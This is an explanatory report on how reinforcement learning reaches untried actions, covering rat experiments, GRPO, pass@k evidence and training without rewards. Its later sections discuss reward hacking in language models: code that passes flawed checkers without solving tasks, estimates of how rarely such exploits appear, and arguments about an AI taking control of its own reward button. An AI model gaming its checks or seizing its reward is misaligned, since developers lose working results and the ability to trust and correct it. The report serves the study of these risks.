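An experiment with rats showed that a learned response can change before the animal experiences any new reward. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), Robinson and Berridge trained 12 rats that had never lacked salt. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube squirted water three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by a squirt of sugar water, and a third lever was followed by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

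The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of salt deficiency, a state the rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without any salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it, and they pressed it over 1,000 per cent more than on any earlier day. Their behaviour toward the other two levers did not change. The rats tasted the salt solution in their new state only after this test, and their facial reactions showed that they liked it. Once their salt levels were back to normal, the lever lost much of its attraction, although they had not tasted the strong solution again.

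If a learner stored only a value for the salt lever, that value would be negative, and the learner would need new, pleasant tastes of salt to raise it. In *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) proposed a formula in which the animal's bodily state changes the stored value directly. Robinson and Berridge use a version that adds $\log \kappa$ to the learned value, where $\kappa$ depends on bodily state. During training $\kappa$ is 1, so the added term is zero. If the learned value were −2, a $\kappa$ of about 55 would raise it by 4 to 2, making the lever attractive at once.

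Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, say that this formula describes the change but doesn't explain how the brain computes it. They argue that the rats must have remembered that the lever predicted *saltiness*, because remembering only that it predicted something unpleasant couldn't have singled out the right lever. Some mechanism must also connect a lack of salt to the value of a salty taste. Byrnes (2024) argues in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* that this mechanism is an innate circuit, because salt deficiency can kill an animal before it learns by trial and error. On this account, a memory of what the lever predicted and an inherited rule about when salt is good substituted for the missing reward.

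But the rats' approach to the lever was a *Pavlovian* response, one that a cue triggers whether or not the response achieves anything, so the experiment doesn't show rats choosing an untried action because they predicted its reward. The lever wasn't salty, and pressing it had never produced salt. The rats had also practised approaching and nibbling the sugar lever, which Robinson and Berridge accept may have helped. The change doesn't need sophisticated planning either. Dayan and Berridge cite an older study in which rats without a neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, still changed their response to salt cues when they needed salt.

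Rats often do worse when they have to act to get the outcome. Byrnes describes an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the researchers later tested them thirsty, with neither device working, the rats didn't favour the lever. Rats that had drunk sugar water while thirsty pressed it much more. The rats seemed to need that experience before they acted as if sugar water were especially good for thirst.

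Byrnes suggests that delay explains the difference. The salt lever was out for eight seconds and the squirt followed immediately, whereas a rat that pressed the lever for sugar water then had to walk to the drink and open a flap. In a related study, rats that had learned to press a food lever while hungry kept pressing it when full, but rarely opened the flap in front of the food. Hunger affected flap opening directly, but affected lever pressing only after experience. Dayan and Berridge discuss another explanation, that the rats can predict the new value but are unsure of it, so they act out of habit until they have tasted the outcome.

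Stouffer and White (2005), in *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats*, found behavior closer to a choice. The rats drank salt solution in one compartment and water in another on alternate days. When they could later move between the compartments with nothing to drink in either, rats short of sodium preferred the salt compartment and other rats preferred the water compartment. The preferences reversed when the researchers switched which rats were short of sodium.

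An artificial agent can do the same if it has a model that predicts specific outcomes and a rule that assigns a value to outcomes it hasn't experienced. A programmer can supply the rule, as evolution presumably did for salt. If the agent has to learn the rule from past rewards, it is again valuing new outcomes by generalising from similar ones and can be wrong in the same ways.

### Demonstrations, text and other agents' records

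Demonstrations can raise an action's probability quickly. Suppose the two-button agent gives B a probability of one in a million and a trainer shows it B as the correct answer. With a step size of 0.1 on its softmax logits, the agent needs about 74 such examples before it presses B half the time. The exact policy gradient needed about 560,000 steps with the same step size. The examples raise B's probability even if B is a bad choice, because the update uses the demonstrator's choice in place of the reward. If the demonstrator was wrong, the agent's own rewards can correct the mistake once it presses B regularly.

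*Pretraining* applies the same kind of update on a much larger scale. A language model learns to predict the next token throughout a huge collection of text, with each token serving as a label. A model trained on many worked proofs, arguments or computer programs may produce similar ones the first time it gets a suitable prompt, before it has received any reward. Because it uses the same parameters for every prompt, it can also combine familiar pieces into an answer that appears nowhere in the text. When reinforcement learning starts, some actions that the model has never taken in training are therefore already likely, while others are so unlikely that it may never sample them.

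An instruction can make an action likely without changing any parameters. A model might give B a probability of one in a million when its prompt only describes the buttons, and 0.9 when the prompt adds "press the second one". Whoever wrote the instruction supplied the information about B, and earlier training taught the model to follow such instructions. Once the model presses B and gets a reward of 10, the update reinforces B for prompts that contain the instruction. B may also become somewhat more likely for prompts without the instruction, because they share the same parameters.

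Records of another agent's actions and rewards are even more informative, because they include the missing reward. How much they help depends on the learning rule. An agent with a table can use them to update its entry for B, just as it can use forgone payoffs, and a few recorded presses may be enough to make it choose B.

A policy-gradient learner may learn very little from the same records. To estimate the gradient of its own policy from another agent's actions, it has to multiply each update by its own probability of the action divided by the other agent's. If the other agent pressed B half the time and this one presses it once in a million, the ratio is 0.000002. A recorded press with an error of 9 then raises B's logit by about 0.0000018, whereas a press of its own would raise it by 0.9. The correction makes the average update match the current policy's gradient, which is tiny for a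 rare action.

Records from other agents have gaps too, so if none of them pressed a third button, the agent must again estimate its value by generalising. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes that off-policy temporal-difference learning isn't guaranteed to reach the best value function even with a linear approximation, so more data about other actions doesn't always produce better estimates.

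### Learning to explore

An agent can also learn, from many earlier tasks, that trying alternatives is a good strategy. Suppose each task allows ten presses on two buttons. One button gives a reward of 10 per press and the other gives 1, assigned at random for each task. The agent is a network with memory, so its choices can depend on which buttons it has pressed in the current task and what rewards it received. If it always presses the left button, it earns an average of 55 per task. If it starts with the left button and switches to the right when the left gives only 1, it earns an average of 95.5.

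Policy gradient can reinforce this switching rule across thousands of tasks, provided the agent sometimes switches by chance. The agent's designers can then freeze its parameters and give it a new task. If the left button gives a reward of 1, the agent will press the right button next, although it has never pressed that button in this task. It switches because a reward of 1 in earlier tasks usually meant that the other button was better.

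Examining only the outer learning rule, the one that changed the parameters, is therefore no longer enough. The trained network can behave as if it had an exploration bonus and a model of the task even if that rule contains neither. The network's memory of the current task changes its behavior, as parameter updates do in a simpler agent, and it can do so after a single press.

What the agent learns to try depends on the tasks it trained on. Suppose the left button always gives a reward of 1, while the right one gives 10 in one task out of ten and −10 in the rest. If the agent tries the right button first and then keeps pressing whichever is better, its expected total reward over $n$ presses is $1.9n - 9.9$. If it always presses the left button, the total is $n$. With ten presses per task, exploring gives 9.1 instead of 10, so training discourages it. With 20 presses, it gives 28.1 instead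 of 20, so training encourages it. A network trained on the short tasks may therefore not press the right button in a much longer task, where trying it would be worthwhile.

The same problem applies to strategies. If the agent never switched buttons during its training tasks, it never received the higher total reward that switching brings, so its rewards didn't push it toward switching. Demonstrations, shared parameters or a model could still make switching more likely, as they could for a single action.

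### The claim that survives

Suppose two worlds differ only in button B, which gives a reward of 10 in one and −10 in the other. An agent starts with the same parameters in both and makes the same random draws. Its policy will be the same in both worlds until it receives something that differs between them, such as B's reward, a record of what happened when someone else pressed B, or an accurate description of B. This is true for any learning rule, with or without shared parameters, planning or memory.

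An untried action can become more likely, since a disappointing result from a habit can shift some probability to untried actions. But an action's actual reward can't affect the agent until information about that reward reaches it, and "never tried, so never reinforced" is correct in that sense.

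## What reinforcement learning reaches in language models

Developers often train language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code that has to pass tests. The reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. If a model never solves a problem, all its attempts get the same reward, just like the presses of an agent that only ever presses button A. But pretraining has already made many good solutions likely, and what the model learns on one problem carries over to others through shared parameters. Researchers therefore disagree about how far this training can extend what a model can do.

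### Scoring rollouts against their group

GRPO, the method from the key-and-hammer experiment, scores each rollout against the average of its group of attempts at the same problem. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues give the advantage of rollout $i$ in a group of $k$ as

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. The update pushes up the probability of every token in an above-average rollout and pushes down the probability of every token in a below-average one.

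If one of 16 rollouts is correct, the mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.242. The correct rollout then has an advantage of about 3.87 and each wrong one about −0.26. If eight are correct, the advantages are 1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives a rare success more weight, though some versions of GRPO leave this step out.

Since equal rewards give no update, a group is useful only if it contains both right and wrong answers. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a group of 16 attempts contains both with probability $1 - p^{16} - (1-p)^{16}$.

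| Success probability | Groups of 16 that give an update |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.997% |
| 0.05 | 56% |
| 0.001 | 1.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.0016% |

Suppose training returns to the same problem 100 times and samples 16 solutions each time, while the model's policy for that problem stays the same. A solution with a probability of 0.001 per sample has about an 80 per cent chance of appearing at least once, and one with a probability of one in a million has a 0.16 per cent chance.

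GRPO also uses *clipping*, which limits how far one batch of rollouts can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20 per cent, a token's probability can rise from 0.5 to 0.6 before the update stops pushing it up, but from 0.001 it can rise only to 0.0012.

Because of shortcuts like clipping, GRPO doesn't follow the policy gradient exactly. Oertell and colleagues tested the effect of this by assigning rewards at random, so that all policies get the same average reward and the true gradient is zero. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems. Two methods that stay closer to the policy gradient left its accuracy unchanged, but GRPO raised it in one run and lowered it in another. In a two-armed bandit with equally good arms, GRPO also drifted toward whichever arm the starting policy had favoured. A better score after GRPO training therefore doesn't prove that the model learned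 anything from the rewards.

### Pass@k and the evidence for sharpening

The dispute is about whether training adds abilities or *sharpens* existing ones, meaning that it makes the model produce solutions more reliably that it could already produce sometimes. Most of the evidence uses *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

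Averaged over many problems, pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large $k$, pass@k is closer to the share of problems the model can solve at all. Training can raise one and lower the other, as in this made-up benchmark with two problems:

| | Success rate, problem 1 | Success rate, problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.3 | 0.02 | 16% | 99.7% |
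| After training | 0.95 | 0.0001 | 47.5% | 51.3% |

The trained model is three times as accurate on a single attempt, but it has almost lost the ability to solve problem 2.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a milder version of this in real models. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The mathematics models were Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models did better with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. During one training run, the success rate on the training problems with one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1 to 42.5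 per cent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell.

With hundreds of attempts, a model might reach some correct answers by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind rare successes on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On the hardest problems each model could solve, the base model gave valid reasoning at least once for 24 out of 25, and the trained model for 23 out of 25. The base model also gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, but this was checked on only two competition problems. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made existing solutions easier to sample and added no new ones. A Qwen model that had learned from a stronger model's written solutions still solved many more problems than its base model as the number of attempts, $k$, grew.

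These pass@k values depend on how the models generated their text. At each step, Yue and colleagues discarded the least likely tokens, up to 5 per cent of the total probability. A solution that needs a discarded token has a probability of exactly zero under this setting, however many attempts the model gets.

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared which questions the base and trained models solved. They counted a question as gained if only the trained model solved it at least once, and as lost if only the base model did. For most comparisons, they gave each model between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question. One of their main cases was ProRL, a project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for unusually long and took several measures to keep it exploring. ProRL's developers argue that reinforcement learning can substantially extend a model's reasoning in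 areas where pretraining left it weak.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Some of the gains and losses must be due to chance. If two identical models each make 4,096 attempts at a question they solve once in 4,096 attempts on average, there is a 23 per cent chance that only the first solves it and an equal chance that only the second does. But chance alone would make gains and losses about equally common, and ProRL's model lost more than three times as many questions as it gained. For the Phi4 model, the difference between 16 and 23 is small enough to be due to chance.

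These figures give ProRL's developers some support. Of the 48 questions gained, 39 were outside mathematics, and on three kinds of puzzle an earlier version of the model kept its lead over the base model at the largest number of attempts tested. On other puzzles the lead disappeared. On one graph-colouring task, ProRL's model solved 96 per cent of questions in one attempt and the base model 12 per cent, but with 2,048 attempts both solved all of them. On a leg-counting task, ProRL's model solved 28 per cent in one attempt and the base model 4 per cent, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL's model solved 30 per cent and the base model 40 per cent.

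The base model may have a small chance of solving a gained question. If that chance were 0.0003 per attempt, the model would still fail all 8,192 attempts about 9 per cent of the time.

Further training doesn't have to reduce the number of questions a model can solve. Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one set of mathematics problems in two ways, by supervised learning on written solutions and by reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO. With 256 attempts per question, the supervised model solved at least as many questions as the original model on all six benchmarks, while the reinforcement-trained model solved fewer on four. On Minerva, the reinforcement-trained model scored 41 per cent with one attempt, against 36 per cent for the supervised model, but with 256 attempts it scored 55 per cent against 67.

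### New combinations of old steps

Whether an ability counts as new depends partly on whether one looks at whole solutions or at their steps. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 20 per cent of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 3,125 attempts, so it has an 8 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 90 per cent, it solves the whole problem in 59 per cent of attempts. Measured by pass@256, this would look like a large new ability, although the model has only become more reliable at each step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning works in roughly this way, combining sub-tasks the base model could already solve into long chains of reasoning that it lacked.

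But a model that has learned the steps doesn't always put them together, as Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They wrote 25 functions that change a piece of text, for instance by removing its vowels, and gave them meaningless names like "func_16". A Level 2 problem applies one function to the output of another, a Level 3 problem uses three functions, and so on. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each function does on its own, then gave copies of this model different further training and tested them on functions that the further training had not used.

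| Further training | Accuracy on Level 2 | Accuracy on Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near zero |
| Supervised learning on the model's own correct Level 2 solutions | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on Level 2 | 64% | 27% |

The first of these models scored about 90 per cent on single functions, so working out each function wasn't the obstacle. In more than half of its failures on Level 3, it ignored that the problem combined several functions. The model trained with reinforcement learning on Level 2 never made that mistake, and most of its errors were in working out a single function.

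On harder levels, more attempts widened the gap between trained and base models, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues saw. On Level 5, a model trained on both single functions and pairs led the base model by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues suggest that earlier studies missed such gains because they used tasks that the base models already did well on when given many attempts, so there was little reason for training to produce anything new.

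The practice also helped with a different task, Countdown, in which the model uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. A model that had learned the basic skills of Countdown solved about 17 per cent of problems with three numbers. After reinforcement learning on combinations of text functions, with no further training on Countdown, it solved 35 per cent.

This still doesn't show that rewards can teach a model something it has never done. Yuan and colleagues sampled 16 rollouts per problem and dropped every problem where all 16 were right or all 16 were wrong, so each update on Level 2 used at least one of the model's own correct two-function answers. Correct answers to longer combinations also became more likely because they need the same procedure. The model never had to produce a correct Level 5 answer during training, just as the agent with shared features could come to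 favour the large red button before pressing it.

Other experiments also suggest that a model needs practice in combining skills. *OMEGA* (2025) tested models after reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills. They often solved more than 69 per cent of problems that needed one skill, but almost always did poorly when a problem needed two. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. Yuan and colleagues attribute the poor results on combined problems to training that didn't reward combining skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but that practice on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

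*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues' result. Its models had to solve chains of three to five calculations, each using the result of the one before. Reinforcement learning helped a lot if earlier supervised training had included chains of two. Without that training it didn't help at all, even though the model could do the calculations separately. The paper notes this conflict. The results may differ because the models started with different success rates. Yuan and colleagues let their model practise on pairs, which it sometimes got right, while the chains here had at least three parts. Neither experiment tests this explanation directly.

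The evidence for sharpening is strong for the models and benchmarks that Yue, Wu and their colleagues tested, where the base model could also solve nearly every question the trained model solved. The work on combinations shows that this isn't a general limit on reinforcement learning, but it relies heavily on artificial tasks, which Yuan and colleagues list as a limitation. The largest model in any of these comparisons has 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

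### When every rollout fails

The whole dispute concerns training that produces at least some successes. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons, describes a run that had none. The task was so far beyond the base model that every attempt in every group failed, and the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps.

Such failures are common even on standard training problems. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 32 attempts at each problem in a widely used mathematics collection, and it failed every attempt on more than half of them. Some training programs automatically discard these problems to save computing time, so the model is never trained on the ones that are hardest for it.

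*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tested methods designed for rare rewards on a path-finding task. The model is given a list of connections that form a star, with ten branches of ten points each, and must write out the path from the centre to the end of one branch. The base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never did this correctly. After training with plain GRPO or any of three more elaborate methods, its success rate was still zero.

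Two of the elaborate methods score each step of an attempt separately. VinePPO samples continuations from just before and just after a step, and scores the step by the change in success rate. When all the continuations fail, the score is $0 - 0 = 0$, so even a correct step gets no credit. Progress Rewards uses a helper model's success rates instead. When Prakash and Buvanesh supplied helpers that could solve the task, about half of the steps got nonzero scores. The trained model still failed, and its answers often turned into repeated characters or words. The researchers suspect that the helper's behaviour was too different from the model's own.

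The fourth method rewards the model if any of several attempts succeeds, which should encourage variety. Qu and colleagues tested a similar idea on hard mathematics problems by training directly on pass@k. The model did worse than with ordinary training, and its results worsened as $k$ grew. When all $k$ attempts fail, their combined reward is still zero.

They also tried an entropy bonus and, separately, a looser clipping limit so that rare successes could have more effect. Neither made more problems solvable than ordinary training did, and both made the model's choice of tokens increasingly random. Solutions to these problems can run to thousands of tokens, so random variation in single tokens is very unlikely to produce a missing idea.

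### Easier problems and partial solutions

Prakash and Buvanesh solved the path-finding task without changing the learning rule. They used smaller stars, with five branches of five points, for half of the training problems. The model could sometimes solve these, and it gradually learned the large stars too. A model trained only on the smaller stars reached about 65 per cent on the large ones, which it had never solved before.

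The choice of easier problems mattered. When the smaller stars had only two branches, the model often checked two branches of the large stars and then answered. When each branch had only two points, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections and never learned to go back and try another branch. Both mixtures left its success rate on the large stars at zero. But a mixture of all the sizes worked, so the researchers didn't have to know in advance which size would help.

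Qu and colleagues had much less success with adding easier problems in mathematics. They mixed 256 hard problems with 256 that the base model solved about 30 per cent of the time. The model improved faster on the hard problems at first, but levelled off below where it got by training on the hard problems alone. Mixing in problems with a success rate of about 60 per cent gave worse results. In a smaller test with one hard problem and one closely related easy problem, the model needed many more training steps to solve the hard problem than it did without the easy one. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, in which updates from problems the model can already solve slow its progress on others.

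The likely difference is that a large star needs the same procedure as a small one, repeated more times, while a hard mathematics problem may need an idea that the easier ones don't use. Prakash and Buvanesh say it is an open question whether their result extends to mathematics or programming.

A more direct remedy is to give the model part of the answer. Qu and colleagues put the opening of a correct solution in the prompt, tell the model to build on it, and reward only a correct final answer. Suppose a problem needs an idea that the model thinks of once in a million attempts, and that the model solves the problem 20 per cent of the time when it has the idea. Without help, it succeeds once in five million attempts. If the prompt contains the idea, it succeeds 20 per cent of the time, and 97 per cent of groups of 16 attempts contain at least one success.

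This doesn't yet solve the original problem, because the model must also become more likely to reach the idea by itself. If training raises the finishing rate to 90 per cent but leaves the idea as rare as before, the model without the hint still succeeds less than once in a million attempts. Qu and colleagues train on each problem both with and without the hint, and report that the improvement carries over to attempts without it. They attribute this to the model going back over the hint in its own reasoning, which makes the situations it reaches with and without the hint overlap.

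After this training, the model solved 10 per cent more of the hard problems within 16 attempts than it did after ordinary reinforcement learning. On standard mathematics competitions, pass@1 reached up to 58 per cent, against 48 per cent for the base model, and pass@16 rose from 77 to 83 per cent. The missing information came from people or other sources that already had a solution, so the method can't help with problems that nobody has solved. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, that on problems with no correct rollouts the model needs some outside structure before it can learn from rewards.

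### Training on failures alone

A failed attempt can still change the policy if the trainer penalises it. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* reports that penalising wrong answers, without reinforcing correct ones, raised pass@k above the base model's for every $k$ up to 256. Training only on correct answers raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k for large $k$.

In the plain update from the start of this report, training only on wrong answers is the same as using a baseline of 1, and training only on correct answers is the same as using a baseline of 0:

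| Baseline | Error for a correct answer | Error for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | +1 | 0 |

The baseline drops out of the exact gradient, so it matters only when the model learns from samples. Suppose a model has two correct methods for a problem and no longer makes mistakes. With a baseline of 1, the model stops changing and keeps both methods. With a baseline of 0, each use of a method makes that method more likely, so chance can lead the model to use one method almost all the time. This doesn't hurt its accuracy on this problem, but the other method might be the one that works on a harder problem. Chung and colleagues found the same effect in bandits, where a higher baseline kept policies trying alternatives.

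With a baseline of 1, a group produces an update even when all its rollouts fail. But, as with other penalties, most of the probability taken from the failed answers goes to answers the model already favoured. Large penalties can also do damage. When nearly all attempts fail, the method that rewards any success among several attempts puts very large weights on the failures. Prakash and Buvanesh found that this made their model produce longer and longer answers that repeated the same characters.

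Old data make the problem worse. In large training systems, the model copy that generates rollouts is often several updates behind the copy that learns from them, so some rollouts contain mistakes the learner no longer makes. Osband tested this on the handwritten-digit task, using guesses from a copy 1,000 updates behind. Plain policy gradient was wrong 90 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. A standard correction for old data reduced the error to about 8 per cent, and his delight weighting, which gives less weight to rare failures, reduced it to 2 per cent.

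### Loss of entropy

As training makes a model more confident, its entropy usually falls and its attempts become more alike. Sixteen nearly identical rollouts are little better than one at finding a new solution. Yue and colleagues tested whether this explains why trained models fall behind base models at large $k$. They raised the trained model's *temperature*, which spreads probability more evenly over tokens, until its entropy matched the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lower entropy is only part of the reason.

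Token entropy can be a poor measure of how varied a model's answers are. Wu and colleagues found that some trained models had become less certain about the next token on average but more certain about the final answer. A model can word its reasoning in many ways and still reach the same wrong result. This may also be why the entropy bonus in Qu and colleagues' experiment made the text more random without making more problems solvable.

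### Exploits that start out rare

A model can earn a high reward for behaviour the developers didn't want. In *reward hacking*, it exploits a flaw in the scoring, for example by getting a program to pass its tests without solving the task. Training reinforces a successful exploit just as it reinforces a correct solution, but either must first appear in a rollout.

Earlier training or a prompt can make an exploit more likely to appear. In Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking, the researchers first gave their models knowledge of the hacks, so the study can't show how often models would discover them through reinforcement learning alone.

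If developers could measure an exploit's probability before training, they could estimate whether a run will ever sample it. EleutherAI, an AI research group, tried to do this for exploits too rare to count easily. Its researchers used programming problems with deliberately flawed checking programs, each with a hint that gave enough information to exploit the flaw. They trained the model GPT-OSS-20b on some types of exploit and tested it on other types at several checkpoints, which are copies saved at different stages of training.

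Their method, *importance sampling*, makes the rare event common and then corrects for having done so. The researchers trained a second copy of the model to produce exploits, took the opening words of its reasoning, and had the original model continue from there. Each exploit that followed then counted in proportion to

$$\frac{\text{probability of the opening words under the original model}}{\text{probability of the opening words under the second copy}}$$

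If the second copy produces an opening with probability 0.01 and the original model produces it with probability 0.00000001, each exploit counts as a millionth of an exploit.

At the first checkpoint, the researchers also measured the exploit rate directly. They found exploits in two of about 10,000 ordinary attempts and report a rate of about 0.00029. The importance-sampling estimate was 0.000000003, about 100,000 times too low. Later in training, when exploits were common, the estimates were within a factor of about four of the measured rate, though some were above 1, which is impossible for a probability.

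The early estimates were too low because the second copy reasoned openly about exploits, while the original model mostly reached them without doing so. At one early checkpoint, the reasoning behind 62.5 per cent of the 56 exploits contained no words such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". In those cases, the model seemed to have reasoned normally and written code that happened to exploit the flaw. At a later checkpoint, only 17 per cent of exploits lacked such words.

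An error this large matters for predicting what a training run will reinforce. Suppose a run samples two million rollouts on problems like these. At the measured rate, about 600 would contain an exploit, even if training never made exploits more common. At the estimated rate, the chance of even one exploit would be about 0.6 per cent, so a developer relying on the estimate might wrongly conclude that the run was safe.

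The trend in the estimates was much more useful than their size for predicting which types of exploit would later appear in more than 10 per cent of attempts. By the second or third checkpoint, the trend ranked all six cases that later passed this threshold above all ten that didn't. Predictions based on openings written by an unrelated language model were hardly better than chance.

The researchers warn that this prediction task was probably too easy. Eight of the ten negative cases came from models that had never trained on exploits, so the task was mostly to tell those models apart from one that had. They also used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. Supervised examples make exploits more likely whether or not the model ever produces one, and the measured rate rose to 61 per cent by the last checkpoint. A reinforcement learner with the same initial rate would have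 to sample an exploit and be rewarded for it before exploits became more likely.

Direct counting can also miss rare exploits. For four types of exploit, the researchers saw none in about 4,000 attempts at the first checkpoint. If the true rate had been 0.0003, they would still have seen none about 30 per cent of the time. At that rate, a run with two million rollouts on those problems would sample about 600 exploits.

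## Arguments from what training would reward

People often predict how an AI system will turn out by asking what its training would reward. One argument is that raters like flattering answers, so training will make a model flatter them. Another is that a system that controlled its own reward could give itself the maximum, so training will make it try to take control. Both are counterfactual reward arguments. Taking control would earn far more reward, but the prediction about flattery is much better supported because of premises that neither argument states.

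### The missing premises

In its short form, the argument goes like this:

1. The behaviour would earn more reward than what the agent does now.
2. Training favours what earns more reward.
3. So training will produce the behaviour.

The claim that training favours what gets more reward can mean that, among the actions an agent takes, those with higher rewards tend to become more common, which is roughly how the update works. It can also mean that training finds the highest-reward behaviour available to the agent. The argument depends on this stronger claim, and the two-button agent that always presses A is a counterexample to it.

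To reach the conclusion from the weaker claim, one has to add three premises:

- **Sampling.** The agent produces the behaviour during training, or produces steps toward it that each pay.
- **Credit.** The update links the extra reward to the behaviour. If a behaviour usually appears in rollouts that are bad for other reasons, GRPO can make it rarer even though it helps.
- **Time.** The behaviour becomes common before training ends or the policy settles on something else.

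The convergence theorems leave out how long training takes, so it is easy to overlook. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) gives an example with two ways of getting reward on a set of tasks. An honest attempt succeeds on 80 per cent of the tasks, for an average reward of 0.8, while a hack always gets the full reward of 1. Under the exact gradient, the policy always ends up hacking if training lasts long enough. But if the hack starts out much rarer than honest attempts, the policy first learns to solve the tasks honestly.

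The earlier formula for escaping a habit shows how long that phase can last. If the reward gap is 0.2 and the hack starts with a probability of 0.001, the escape takes about 2,500 units of time, or 25,000 updates with a step size of 0.1. If the developers stop after 5,000 updates, the hack's probability has risen only from 0.1 per cent to about 0.125 per cent, although someone who knew only the two rewards would have predicted that the model would learn to hack.

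Chance also matters when the agent learns from samples. In Geodesic's simulations with small batches and large steps, runs that started from the same policy ended up widely spread between the honest solution and the hack, depending on what the agent sampled in the first few steps. Some starting points that led to honest behaviour under the exact gradient sometimes led to hacking with sampled updates.

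### The reward button and the distant drug

The best-known criticism of these arguments is Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner argues against the view that a highly capable trained agent will by default care about reward itself. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

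In one of Turner's examples, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. The robot later works out that the button causes its training updates. If it pressed the button itself, it would get reward without doing any work. Turner argues that it has no reason to press it. Past updates strengthened whatever led the robot to put trash away, such as recognising trash and moving toward it. Pressing the button would change the robot so that it pressed the button more often, and nothing in its training has made it favour that.

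By the premises above, the argument fails because the robot has never pressed the button, so no update has reinforced pressing it. Turner accepts that one early press could change this, because reward would follow and make another press more likely. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can predict what pressing it would do.

His other example concerns a drug that would be extremely rewarding but is on the other side of the world. *Value iteration*, a method with a proof of convergence, works backwards from each reward through all the situations that lead to it. Say the drug gives a reward of 1,000 and is 100 steps away, with a discount factor of 0.99. Its value at the starting point is

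$$0.99^{100} \times 1{,}000 \approx 366$$

A routine that gives a reward of 1 at every step is worth only $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, so the optimal policy is to go and get the drug. But value iteration computes this from a complete map of situations and rewards. A person who learned only from their own rewards would have to get the drug before its reward of 1,000 could affect them. Turner adds that real agents can't try everything, because one that took every available action at least once would soon destroy itself.

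So the theorem doesn't guarantee the trip, but the agent might still make it, since the theorem's conditions are sufficient and may not be necessary. People hear about drugs from others and sometimes seek them out before their first dose. An agent that can predict the drug's reward from a description or a map doesn't need to have tried it to seek it out, as in the earlier example of the hatch to the storeroom.

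In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE (the basic sampled update) and PPO (a widely used refinement of it). The restriction matters because the robot could choose to press the button the first time it had the chance if it had a planner that searched for actions with high predicted reward and correctly predicted what the button does.

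But the type of algorithm alone doesn't determine whether the trained agent optimises reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a discussion from October 2024, points out that a model-free method can train a network that learns to optimise reward, and that a model-based method can produce an agent that doesn't. The outcome also depends on the environment, the amount of data and how close training gets to convergence.

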